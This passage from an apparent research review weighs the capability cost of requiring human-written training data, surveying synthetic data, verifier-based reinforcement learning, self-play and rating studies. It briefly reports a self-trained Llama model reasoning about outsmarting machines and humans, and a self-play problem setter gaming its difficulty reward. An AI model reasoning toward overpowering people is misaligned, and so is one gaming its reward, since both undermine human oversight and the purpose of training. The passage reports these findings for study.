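Other comparisons favour models too, though with weaker controls. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, kept the questions in four reasoning datasets and replaced the answers with ones from a stronger model. They found that small models trained on 1,000 examples per dataset did much better with the new answers, and attributed this to tidier formatting and good step-by-step working. However, some original answers contained no working, and a program had generated one of the datasets, so this is only partly a comparison of model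 and human data. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, states that synthetic mathematics data outperformed human-written data in training, and that the developers weighted their mix heavily towards it. This is useful evidence of what a commercial developer prefers, but the report gives no scores to support the claim.

### Code and the verification ceiling

The advantage largely disappears in code. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, also from Cohere, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either human or synthetic solutions to the same programming problems. The share of test problems the model solved at the first attempt differed by no more than one percentage point between the two. The researchers call synthetic code a practical alternative but say human code has broader coverage. Both sets consisted of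 solutions rather than records of a search, which probably explains much of the difference from the mathematics results.

The study's main subject is what limits synthetic code. In the usual procedure, a model writes several programs for each problem and another set of prompts produces unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. The developer keeps a program only if it passes a set fraction of the tests, normally all of them. In symbols, the training set is

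D = {(p, s) : V(s; T) ≥ τ}

where *p* is a problem, *s* a proposed solution, *T* the tests, *V* the fraction of tests that the solution passes, and τ the threshold. Since the tests decide what enters the training set, the data can be no better than they are. Gureja and colleagues call this limit the verification ceiling.

Suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the model-written tests include no lists of even length. Programs that mishandle such lists will pass and go into the training data. If the tests do include an even-length list but give the wrong expected answer, every correct program will fail, and the training data will contain either only wrong programs for that problem or none at all.

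Both kinds of error seem to be common. Expert programmers reviewed the tests for 300 synthetic Python solutions and judged 21 percent of the tests correct and complete. Another 54 percent were correct but incomplete. Of the programs that the synthetic tests had rejected, 49 percent passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the verdicts from synthetic and expert tests was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 between those from junior and senior experts.

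Stricter filtering helped only up to a point. Requiring two passed tests instead of one improved the trained model by about three points, but requiring three or four made it worse again, because the filter removed hard problems more often than easy ones. In a separate experiment, a mix weighted towards hard problems beat one weighted towards easy problems by six points. Accepting programs that passed 60 to 80 percent of their tests usually worked better than requiring them to pass every test, provided the tests were thorough.

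Correctness still matters to some extent. The researchers trained models on one solution to each of 41,000 problems, using either solutions that passed their tests or solutions that failed. The model trained on passing solutions scored three points higher. Du and colleagues found that wrong solutions work as well as right ones, but training on their 50 long solutions probably does little more than get a capable model to work in a way it already could. Training on tens of thousands of programs also teaches it what correct code looks like.

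In these experiments, models also wrote better tests than people did. Showing the test writer a candidate solution and asking for edge cases improved the trained model by three points, and asking for tests that would distinguish between rival solutions added another point. Developers can therefore raise the ceiling without hiring people to write tests.

### Learning from a verifier

Reinforcement learning with a verifier removes the need for a written solution. The model makes several attempts at each problem, say eight, and the verifier scores each one 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then favours the attempts that scored above the average for that problem.

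One widely used algorithm decides how strongly to reinforce or discourage an attempt by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm applies the same value to every token of an attempt, including any false starts that led to a right answer. Training can therefore preserve and increase long exploratory working if it tends to lead to right answers, whether or not any person would have written it down.

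If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the chance of this as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *G* is the size of the group. For a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight are wasted. The scarce input is thus a steady supply of problems at the edge of what the model can do, and the edge moves as the model improves.

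DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the method famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples from people or other models. This became known as the "zero" setting, where "zero" refers only to the worked examples. The problems and their reference answers still came from curated collections.

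Some evidence suggests that a model gains more by learning from its own attempts than by imitating solutions, even perfect ones. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that a simple program generates by filling in templates, so neither a person nor a language model writes them. In one experiment, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems of this kind.

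| Training | Accuracy on new puzzles | Score on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.36 |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 77% | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65% | 0.48 |

The real questions require a model to combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, and the score measures overlap with the right answer. Models trained by imitation learned the puzzles better, but reinforcement learning led to more improvement on real questions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, imitation slightly lowered the score on real questions, while reinforcement learning raised it from 0.59 to 0.67. Training on real questions of the same type still worked better than training on any of the puzzles.

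### A model that sets its own problems

Models might replace human-written problems as well as human-written solutions. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) found in an early test that questions written by GPT-4 Turbo were nearly as effective as an equal number of real ones. The main advantage of the model-written questions was quantity, since the researchers expanded two real collections of about 7,500 questions each to 960,000 and 480,000.

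Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Absolute Zero*, where a single model sets and solves its own problems, a form of self-play. Every problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model must predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

The model sets a problem by writing a program and an input, after looking at some of its earlier problems. A Python interpreter runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different results on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the answer key. The model then attempts the problem, and Python checks the answer.

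In one case, the program took a list of numbers and a target, computed the list's running totals, and returned the earlier of two totals that differed by the target. The model had to find an input that made the program return 1. It first tried the list [1, 2] with target 1, but the totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1. The answer counted because the program gave the right output, even though the model had used a different input when it set the problem.

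The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If *s* is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1
r = 0, if s is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves six times scores 0.25, one that it solves twice scores 0.75, and one that it solves once scores 0.875. A problem that it always or never solves scores zero. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to problems that the model solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Liu and colleagues later used 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, which is highest when half of them do.

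In the best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.4 percent across tests of code and mathematics, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, which had 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6 percent. But the first model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which had extra training in code, while the second started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the plain version, their method reached 46.8 percent, 1.8 points less than the model trained on human-curated problems.

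Other comparisons are mixed. Among models that started from the coder version, training on self-set problems beat training on 22,000 curated coding problems by at least six points. On a Llama model from Meta, training on curated mathematics problems did better, scoring 20.5 percent against 19.2 percent for self-set problems. In mathematics alone, the best self-taught 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1 percent, while several models trained on curated mathematics problems scored between 41 and 46 percent. *Absolute Zero* shows that a model can improve a great deal without new human problems, but not that the problems it generates are better than human ones.

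The Llama model also occasionally produced worrying passages of reasoning, including one about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers named this the "uh-oh moment" and called for continued oversight. Several such passages from one small model are weak evidence of a trend, but they show why people who worry about drifting values would want some human material in such a loop, since Python checks only the answer.

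### Self-play in 2026

More recent work has found that self-play tends to stall when nothing outside the loop guides it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) studied this in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. One copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them. The usual method rewards the setter for problems that the solver finds hard but possible. Over a long run, the setter learned to exploit this reward. More than 80 percent of its problems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 percent in the original collection. These problems were difficult in a tedious way, and the solver learned little from them.

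Bailey and colleagues made two changes. They gave the setter a specific unsolved problem each time and asked it for an easier related one. They also had a third copy of the model, the guide, score each new problem for relevance and clarity. On 3,323 target problems, the estimated long-run share solved was 7 percent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of these problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

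Connecting the setter to existing problems mattered more than adding the guide. Removing the guide lowered the estimated long-run solve rate only from 67.1 to 65.5 percent, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty of the estimate. When the setter worked from a fixed prompt with no target problem and no guide, self-play gave no gain over training on the original problems alone. The setter generated many difficult problems, but they did not help solve the targets. The target problems came mainly from a collection of school, contest and undergraduate mathematics that software had translated into Lean. Human judgment also shaped the guide, because the researchers read generated problems throughout a long trial run and rewrote its instructions whenever they saw a new flaw.

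*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposed problem if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference tasks. When the reference tasks came from outside, this method beat *Absolute Zero*'s on average in both code and mathematics. In Lean, where the solver's own verified proofs served as the reference, the model proposing problems learned to copy the examples it was shown, and the researchers had to add a reward for novelty. Both projects improved self-play by giving it a target, which makes it less self-contained.

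Liu and colleagues applied self-play to longer tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household or operating a set of simulated apps. The setter explores the environment, carries out a task and saves the final state. The solver then has to reach the same state from a description of the task. The task is certainly possible because the setter has already done it. The solver also earns partial credit for intermediate steps, so the model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails.

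| Training problems | Household | Science laboratory | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Set by the model | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Made by people | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Set by the model, then made by people | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

Human-made problems beat self-play alone in all three environments, though only narrowly for the apps, where Liu and colleagues used a larger model (30 billion parameters instead of 4 billion). The app environment's developers reported that generating their data took five months of human work. Models trained on both did best, but they had 200 steps of self-play before the same training on human problems, so some of their advantage may come from more training.

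### What people still supply

These methods leave different jobs to people.

| Method | Problems | Working | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a reasoning model (Du and colleagues) | People | Model | Reference answers, used to select solutions |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and similar | Curated collections | Model | Reference answers or tests |
| *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues) | Model | Model | Python |
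| Guided self-play in Lean (Bailey and colleagues) | Existing collection, plus the model's variations | Model | Lean |
| Self-play in simulated environments (Liu and colleagues) | Model | Model | States reached in environments that people built |
| Template puzzles (Kabra and colleagues) | Program with human-designed rules | Model | The same program |

In every row of the table, the model writes the worked solutions. Claims that synthetic data is "better than human data" in mathematics and reasoning rest mainly on those solutions. A floor that required people to write a large share of them would probably reduce capability badly in difficult mathematics and much less in code. Applying the floor to rollouts too would be even more drastic.

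None of these methods is free of human data, because they all start from a pretrained model and most human text enters during pretraining. The gains from self-play also depend largely on the starting model. *Absolute Zero* reports gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively, and 3.2 points for the weaker Llama model.

Human-made problems are much easier to require. They match or beat model-made ones in most of the direct comparisons, and a developer can add synthetic problems as long as the floor allows it. Such a floor might even push developers towards what works best. But contest problems and proof checkers carry almost no information about how an AI system should treat people, so a high human share of problems could do very little to keep values steady.

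All of these results also depend on a reliable verifier. The survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that self-play research is concentrated in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and that few studies cover tasks such as creative writing or forming scientific hypotheses. The evidence that models can do without human solutions therefore comes almost entirely from such checkable areas.

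## Where does human data still hold its value?

Human data is most useful where no program can check an answer and people must judge what counts as a good one. In medical advice, professional work and ratings of everyday answers, models tend to learn better when people set the standard. But they seem to need surprisingly few human judgements if people focus on the right cases. Even in these areas, a developer might choose a human share of only a few percent without a requirement to reserve more.

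### Grading rules for medical advice

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested training with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge model uses to grade an answer. One question in its medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The two criteria with the most weight are using the right formula, which yields 780 units, and recommending only about 150 units in the first four hours. An answer also earns credit for explaining why the full dose would be risky.

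The researchers trained models on about 3,500 health questions and tested them on 1,000 others, using criteria that clinicians had written.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, judge with an expert reference answer | 31.7% |
| The same, rubrics a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| The same, rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
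| The same, rubrics a model wrote from expert reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating people's finished answers worked worst, as it did in competition mathematics. The same kind of expert answer became useful once a model turned it into a grading rubric. These rubrics were at least as good as rubrics that people wrote directly, even though the human-written ones had an advantage because the test used the same kind of criteria.

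It is less clear how long experts will keep this role. In a related comparison, GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the model trained on them scored 34.2 percent, almost as high as the model trained on human rubrics. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might close the gap.

### Human and model ratings

For everyday requests, developers rely more on ratings of paired answers, and model ratings are far cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for a model rating and $0.67 for a human one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 prices of less than a cent for a model rating and about $1 to more than $10 for a human one.

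In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found evidence that human judgment can be worth its extra cost when selecting training data for reward models, which score answers. They wanted to improve a starting set of ratings by adding more from public collections. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people decided which new ratings to keep, but by only 0.1 when models decided alone. Showing the models similar comparisons that people had already rated improved their selection by 0.9 points.

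A second experiment makes the human advantage harder to interpret. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which may be noise, since the sets of comparisons differed by up to 0.6. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had a model's notes on what a good answer would need, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. The valuable "human" ratings therefore came from people using models, and anyone setting a human floor would have to decide whether to count them. The finished reward models were also trained on 26 million ratings, while the stage that involved people accumulated only about a million.

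Human and model ratings differ in their kinds of error as well as in price and accuracy. The textbook describes model ratings as "low-noise and high-bias". Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many ratings. But a judge model that favours long answers does so every time, so training on more of its ratings only reinforces that bias.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge models preferred model-written text to expert human writing in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, and that rubrics fitted to the human writing reversed the preference. This bias matters for value drift because a chain of models that rate their successors could strengthen it with every generation.

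### Sending only the hard cases to people

If human ratings are expensive and model ratings are mostly right, a developer can look for the model ratings that are wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in several rounds in *RLTHF*. GPT-4o first rated every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on its ratings. They then looked for comparisons where the reward model disagreed with the rating it had learned from. They reversed the rating if the disagreement was very strong, and had people rate less clear-cut cases. In the next training set, they repeated these human ratings so that the much more numerous model ratings would not outweigh them, and left out many doubtful cases.

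Having people rate only 6 percent of the comparisons in a dataset of conversations raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. After five rounds without any human ratings, agreement was still around 75 percent. Xu and colleagues then trained models on the different sets of ratings and measured how often the new models' answers beat the starting model's.

| Source of ratings | Conversations | Summaries |
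|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% from people, targeted | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The allocation of human ratings mattered more than their number. A rule requiring 50 percent human ratings could make this model worse if the extra ratings were careless. However, Xu and colleagues attribute their advantage over the all-human set to filtering out noisy ratings, and they did not test an equally filtered human set. They also used human ratings already stored in the two datasets instead of collecting new ones, and a model judged the final answers.

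Disagreement between judge models is another way to find hard cases. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model judgements to decide which of two grammar corrections was better. Where human annotators had reached a consensus, unanimous model verdicts matched it 77.4 percent of the time and split verdicts 57.9 percent. The test covered only 100 pairs, but it shows a weakness in the approach. Unanimous verdicts still contradicted the human consensus more than a fifth of the time, and a developer who consulted people only about split verdicts would miss those errors. A bias that all the judges share is also the kind most likely to pass from one generation of models to the next.

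### Self-play without a verifier

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model without any new human ratings. One copy of the model (the Challenger) sets tasks, another (the Solver) answers them, and a separate reward model (the Judge) scores the answers. Training rewards the Solver for high scores and the Challenger for tasks on which the Solver scores badly.

If the Judge is fixed, progress stops once it rates all the Solver's answers as equally good. Chu and colleagues therefore keep training the Judge on pairs of answers, guessing which is better from how the models produced them. They assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

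A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds. With a fixed Judge, it reached only 16.4. Two earlier self-play methods peaked after two rounds.

This is good evidence that the gap is closing, but the process still depends partly on people. The Judge started as a Skywork reward model, which Liu and colleagues had built with the help of human ratings. Chu and colleagues did not compare their method with training on new human data, and all three benchmarks use models as judges, which may share the Judge's preferences. One of the two assumed orderings, that the assembled answer is better than the single attempt, was also unreliable at first. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21 percent of pairs, though this later rose to between 70 and 80 percent. It preferred the Solver's answer to the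 Challenger's in 88 percent of first-round pairs. On one benchmark, the model's creative writing score rose only from 0.9 to 2.2 percent.

### What happens over several rounds

People who want a human floor are mainly concerned with long chains of models, and a small calculation shows how much depends on what developers do with old data. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average. The first learns from a human dataset, and each later model learns from data that its predecessor generated. All datasets are the same size, and each adds a random error with a variance of 1. If developers discard the old data every time, the variance after *n* generations is *n*. If they keep everything, the newest dataset makes up only 1/*n* of the training data, and the variance is

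1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

Because this sum never exceeds 1.65, the error stays bounded even as the human share of the data keeps falling. After five generations, the human share is 20 percent and the sum is 1.46, compared with 5 if developers discard old data.

A consistent bias behaves differently because it continues to grow even when old data is kept. If every generated dataset shifts the average by one unit in the same direction, the bias after five generations is 4 units without the old data and 1.3 with it, rising to 2.6 after twenty generations. A fixed human share would cap the bias, but in the toy model described earlier, a 10 percent share capped it at ten units, which the accumulated data would take more than ten thousand generations to reach. Keeping old data can therefore protect better than a small quota. This protection weakens if datasets grow quickly. When each new dataset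 is as large as all earlier ones combined, the bias grows by half a unit every generation.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested accumulation on real models in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. In each round, they added problems generated by the model to a fixed human dataset, and a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checked the answers. They then retrained the original model on everything collected so far. The control used only the human data. After five rounds, average accuracy on four reasoning tests was as follows.

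| Model | Before training | Human data only | Plus simple self-generated problems | Plus targeted self-generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 71.10% | 71.92% | 71.45% | 72.86% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 59.54% | 60.70% | 60.04% | 61.52% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46.32% | 47.48% | 46.70% | 48.44% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 43.45% | 44.55% | 43.90% | 45.23% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 57.22% | 58.45% | 57.56% | 59.19% |

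None of the models collapsed, but adding simple self-generated problems erased more than half of each model's gain from the human data. Some of the damage also doesn't show in the averages. In one Llama model, accumulated synthetic data strengthened skills that were already good, such as handling money, and weakened poor ones, such as algebra.

The targeted method counters this by finding the model's weak skills and generating problems for them. It then keeps the problems to which the model gives several plausible but different answers. The method beat the human-only control by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and a longer run was still improving after nine rounds, though more slowly. The gains were small, and gpt-5-mini supplied outside knowledge in every round, so the models were not improving entirely on their own. For reasoning tasks with a strong checker, the fixed human set was a useful base that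 good synthetic data could build on. Advice and conduct have no comparable checker, and Luo and colleagues did not test them.

Human text does not always help either. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text the models had generated without any prompt. A Qwen model improved in mathematics and code, although its largest gain in mathematics soon faded. An equal amount of ordinary public text did not improve its mathematics and made its code worse. A Llama model trained on its own text did not improve in mathematics and became worse at code. The researchers conclude that training on self-generated text brings out abilities the model already has, so its value depends on the model as much as on the data.

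### What developers pay people to make

Developers' purchases give some indication of what they think models cannot yet supply. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "the fierce AI data companies", describes a market for tasks, practice environments and grading methods. In one example, a boss tells an assistant, "I want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone, please arrange it." The supplier has to build a simulated company with email, a calendar and a booking system, where the model can work out who the boss means and when both people are free. Experts then write the grading criteria, sometimes more than a hundred for one task.

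These items are expensive. Unnamed industry insiders told the article's reporters that a record of a user's behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $140 to $420), and a complete record of a piece of work about 10,000 yuan. One training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to make a model fairly strong in some specialised fields, which is far less data than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Buyers also expand what they buy, for example by turning 100,000 items into 300,000 variations.

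Investors expect the market to grow. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts to make training data, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025 and was reportedly discussing a valuation of $20 billion in August 2026. Its competitor Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. But valuations depend on expected future sales, and suppliers have an incentive to overstate demand. Huxiu also reports that developers have begun to measure whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers. The developer of Kimi, a leading Chinese model, rarely buys from outside.

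Li and colleagues tested more directly whether people improve such tasks. They had a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, design tests of AI research ability and revise them over ten rounds to make them difficult but fair. Without human direction, its best test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When a person asked in one sentence for a test about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms, Opus scored 83.1. Detailed instructions and a selection of sources lowered this to 65.9. For a test about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed instructions lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

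Each test had just ten tasks, and the undirected model chose its own subject, so the comparison is rough. Li and colleagues expect the human advantage to change as models improve. For now, a few pages of expert direction can apparently improve results in ways that much more work by the model cannot, though those pages would add very little to a human share measured in tokens.

Records of real users seem to matter less. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a coding assistant with simulated users modelled on real conversations. Replacing these users with one generic user lowered the average score from 34.0 to 32.0, while removing the automatic checks on the code lowered it to 25.0.

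### Is human judgement a ceiling?

Some researchers think that relying on people will eventually hold AI back. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argue that if a person rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn strategies whose merits the rater fails to see. They want AI agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, using signals such as exam results or a user's heart rate. Chu and colleagues likewise call human annotation a bottleneck for systems that may surpass people. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around this approach. Sutton has continued to argue that imitating human text is a dead end.

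The success of verifiers in mathematics and code supports Silver and Sutton's argument. The argument is weaker where results take years to appear or where people disagree about which results are good. A tutor that learns only from exam results may teach students to pass exams but hate the subject, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. Silver and Sutton allow for such judgments by letting users set goals and report how satisfied they are, but they reject having people judge actions before the consequences are known. A well-designed floor on human data could count reports of consequences as human data, which would remove part of the conflict.

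In most domains, whether a developer would choose a substantial human share without being told to depends on what the share measures.

| Domain | Most useful human contribution | Substantial human share without a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| General English text in pretraining | Documents | Yes, about two thirds of tokens while good human text is plentiful |
| Competition mathematics | Problems | Yes for problems, no for solutions |
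| Code | Problems | Probably for problems, not needed for solutions |
| Medical advice | Reference answers or grading rules | Probably for these, no for answers to imitate |
| Everyday requests | Ratings of hard cases | No, probably less than 10 percent of ratings |
| Creative writing | Expert writing to calibrate judge models | Unclear, because good comparisons are scarce |
| Professional office work | Tasks, environments and grading rules | Yes for these, no for attempts at the tasks |
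| Tests of research ability | Choice of question and sources | Yes for direction, no for the text of the tests |

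## How large would the tax be at a given share?

For general text, a floor on the share of human text in pretraining has no effect until it exceeds the roughly two thirds that developers would choose anyway. Above that, the extra computing power required depends mostly on how good the human text is. On one collection of educational web pages, a floor of 90 percent would require about 1.3 times as much computing power, and a ban on synthetic text about 32 times as much. On a stronger human corpus, even a complete ban might require only about 1.2 times as much. In reinforcement learning, a floor of 10 percent of tokens would be cheap if developers could fill it with old web text, but extremely expensive if people had to write new text.

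### Where the tax starts

Let L(H) be the loss of a model trained with human share H. A floor *h* rules out every mix with a smaller human share, so the tax is the difference between the best loss the rule allows and the best loss without it:

tax(h) = min L(H) over H ≥ h, minus min L(H) over all H

Suppose a developer's loss is lowest when 68 percent of the tokens are human. A floor of 50 percent allows that mix, so the tax is zero. Under a floor of 90 percent, the developer does best to use exactly 90 percent, because in the law that Roberts and colleagues fitted, loss keeps rising as the mix moves away from its best point. The tax is then the increase in loss, L(90%) − L(68%). The curve is nearly flat just above the best share, so a floor slightly higher than the developer's own choice barely raises the loss.

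The tax also differs by subject. In the fitted law, the best human share was about 23 percent for question answering and zero for mathematics and code. A 50 percent floor would therefore lower capability in all three, though not for general text.

### Four models that differ only in their human share

Roberts and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison. They trained four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, varying only the human share. The table gives scores in BPB, where lower is better, except in the last column, which gives the fraction of questions answered correctly.

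| Human share | General text | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 0.731 | 61.9% |
| 68% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 0.700 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 0.698 | 62.0% |
| 0% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 0.719 | 59.4% |

In mathematics, replacing all the human text lowers the loss by 0.528 BPB. Replacing about a third of it lowers the loss by 0.486 BPB, or 92 percent of the full gain. In code, replacing about a third achieves 89 percent of the full gain. Compared with replacing all the human text, a floor of 68 percent human text would therefore raise the loss by 0.042 BPB in mathematics and 0.058 in code. A floor of 50 percent would raise it by 0.020 and 0.039, respectively. Neither floor would raise the loss on general text.

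But a developer has to choose one mix for everything. If it weights the four BPB columns equally, the 50 percent mix is the best of these four, with an average of 0.769. A floor of 68 percent would raise that average by about 0.01, and a ban on synthetic text would raise it by about 0.27. Equal weights are arbitrary, and a company that sells a coding assistant would put more weight on code and face a higher tax.

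The tax almost disappears in the last column. The model trained only on human text answered 61.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2 percent for the best mix, even though its BPB was clearly worse. The model with no human text did worst. The gain from synthetic text is also uneven in mathematics. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, synthetic text made the result worse, with 2.794 BPB for the all-human model and 3.140 for the half-human one. The code column measures how well a model predicts a reference program, and Roberts and colleagues did not run any code the models wrote. These BPB gaps may overstate or understate what users would notice.

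The 100 percent row has another problem. The human pages lacked the collections of code and mathematics that the rewriter had learned from, and a sample of 6,000 pages contained almost no lines of code. A real developer under a strict floor would add those collections to its training data, so the 0.513 BPB penalty for code mostly reflects the absence of code, not of synthetic text. The same is true of mathematics to a lesser extent. The penalties at 50 and 68 percent are probably overstated for the same reason.

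### From loss to computing power

For general text, the fitted law makes it possible to convert these losses into compute multipliers. With human text alone and the best choice of model size, it gives

L = 0.806 + 67.3 × C⁻⁰·¹¹⁰

where *C* is the number of operations used for training. The constant 0.806 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. The best mixture lowers this constant by 0.0825 and leaves the other term alone. At 10²² operations that other term is 0.261, and a developer that pays a tax *t* can catch up only by training longer, or with a larger model, until the term has shrunk by *t*. This requires

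multiplier = (1 − t/0.261)⁻⁹·¹

For a floor of 90 percent, *t* is 0.0066, or 2.5 percent of the 0.261 term. That term falls very slowly as computing increases, so reducing it by 2.5 percent takes 27 percent more operations.

| Human floor | Tax (BPB) | Multiplier at 10²² operations | Multiplier at 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.0015 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.0066 | 1.27 | 1.9 |
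| 95% | 0.013 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 0.030 | 3.1 | 34 |
| 100% | 0.0825 | 32 | about 100 million |

These figures leave out the computing needed to produce the rewritten text, which is less than 2 percent of the computing budget for a 22-billion-parameter model with a third of its text rewritten. The figures also assume that the developer has as much fresh human text as it wants. At a multiplier of 32, the developer needs a model about 6.4 times larger and 5 times as many tokens.

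The table's rows for human shares of 80 and 90 percent are more reliable than those for 95 and 99 percent. Roberts and colleagues trained models at 80 and 90 percent on budgets up to 10²¹ operations, so those rows are based on real runs at a slightly smaller scale. They trained none between 90 and 100 percent, so the figures for 95 and 99 percent depend on the shape of the fitted curve and may be far off. The curve drops very steeply as the first rewrites are added, and one of the parameters that control this drop had reached the lowest value the fit allowed.

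The computing multiplier of 32 for a complete ban is also uncertain. It falls to 26 if the measured gap between the all-human model and the best mix (0.078) replaces the fitted one. In a separate fit by Roberts and colleagues, the all-human developer needs 12 times as many tokens instead of 5, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 45. That means roughly 200 times the computing if tokens and computing grow together as in the first fit. The figures from both fits are extrapolations, since the all-human developer would have to train far beyond 10²² operations, the largest budget in the study.

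An estimate within the tested range is safer. According to the fitted curves, an unconstrained developer would need about 8 × 10²⁰ operations to match the all-human model trained with 10²², so the multiplier at that smaller scale is about 12.

This is roughly in line with the five- to tenfold speed-up that Kang and colleagues found with smaller models. They also projected that the gap would persist with unlimited data and model size, because almost every mixture they tried had a lower estimated final loss than web text alone. Both studies' results suggest that banning synthetic text would substantially reduce capability when the alternative is a mediocre human corpus.

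The last column of the table shows why scale matters. In the fitted law, the tax at a given floor is a fixed amount of loss, but each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last. At 10²⁶ operations, more computing can lower the loss by at most 0.095, and the tax for a complete ban is 0.0825. No model trained on human text alone, however large, could match a model trained on the mixture with more than about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The separate fit puts that threshold at about 2 × 10²⁴.

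This column extrapolates the law by a factor of ten thousand. The law held up well across a factor of 33, and the gain from rewrites was about the same at every budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. That is some reason to believe the tax stays fixed in BPB, but weak evidence that it does so over four further orders of magnitude. Neither study tested at frontier scale. Kang and colleagues say their trends need checking on models with more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

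### A better human corpus

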